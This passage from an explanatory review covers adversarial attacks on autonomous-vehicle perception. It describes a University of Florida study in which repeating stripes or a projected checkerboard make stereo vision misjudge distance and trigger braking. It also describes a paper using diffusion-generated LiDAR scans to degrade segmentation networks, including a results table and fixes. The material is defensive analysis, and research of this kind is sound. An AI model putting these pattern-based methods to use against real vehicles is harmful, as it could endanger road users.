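All of these tests used models that researchers had downloaded, even where the objects in the photographs were real. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test on physical equipment. The target was stereo vision, in which software compares the pictures from two cameras to estimate distance. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the gap d, in pixels, gives the distance

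$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.2 metres apart. A gap of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software can match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a gap of 15 or 5 pixels instead, which would put the object at 13.3 or 40 metres.

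Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida, with two universities in Japan, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it closer than it was. The error was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, and a small pattern can be sufficient if it is in the right place.

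The tests combined simulations with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's controlled testing facility. They are better evidence about physical systems than tests on stored images, but in its account the university names no commercial product and gives no error rates. The output is also a distance rather than a class label, so the pattern is an unrestricted adversarial example only in the broader sense that a person would still see a vehicle and roughly how far away it is.

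Ordinary fences can have the same effect, which Rampazzi calls a safety problem that can occur without a sophisticated attacker. To address the matching error itself, the team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more stripes.

### Generated LiDAR scans

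LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses, and a vehicle's software can label every point in the resulting scan as road, car, building and so on. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of software with 1,024 artificial scans, which a diffusion model generated from maps of the intended labels. During the second half of the denoising steps, they used the gradient of a labelling network, CENet, to push each scan towards errors. They then tested CENet and another public research network, RangeNet++, entirely on a computer, without a sensor, vehicle or product.

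The table shows how far the networks' scores fell relative to their scores on unattacked generated scans. SegPGD is a norm-bounded attack on the same scans. FRID is a version of FID for LiDAR, and lower values mean the generated scans are closer to real ones.

| Attack | Fall on CENet | Fall on RangeNet++ | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, medium strength | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
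| Diffusion, high strength | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

SegPGD with a limit of 0.016 beat both diffusion attacks on both networks, and its scans had a better FRID, so on these figures removing the norm limit gave the attacker no advantage. Bouras and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which their medium-strength attack transfers to RangeNet++ much better than SegPGD with the smallest limit.

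The scores were also very low before any attack. The measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, where 100 is perfect. CENet scored 9.19 on the generated scans and RangeNet++ scored 18.91, so both were already failing on most classes. The results for cars are more informative because RangeNet++ started at 68.5, then fell to 31.3 under the medium-strength attack. That is a real weakness in the network, but it is little evidence of the risk to a vehicle on the road, where an attacker would have to make a sensor record the scan.

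### Demonstrated weaknesses and recorded attacks

The Florida team demonstrated a vulnerability in physical equipment, and Bouras and colleagues demonstrated one in software. Neither those studies nor the audit records anyone using such a method against a system in service. Such a record would need to include the input, the system's response, and some evidence that a person chose the input to cause the error, because without that evidence a car braking for a striped fence would be considered an ordinary malfunction.

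The lack of such records in these studies is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. An operator who finds a misread photograph may have no reason to suspect that anyone selected it, and an unaltered photograph contains no trace of tampering. Gilmer and colleagues describe practices that are closer to real use, such as spammers drawing their advertisements as images, but these are crude and require no knowledge of the classifier's weights.
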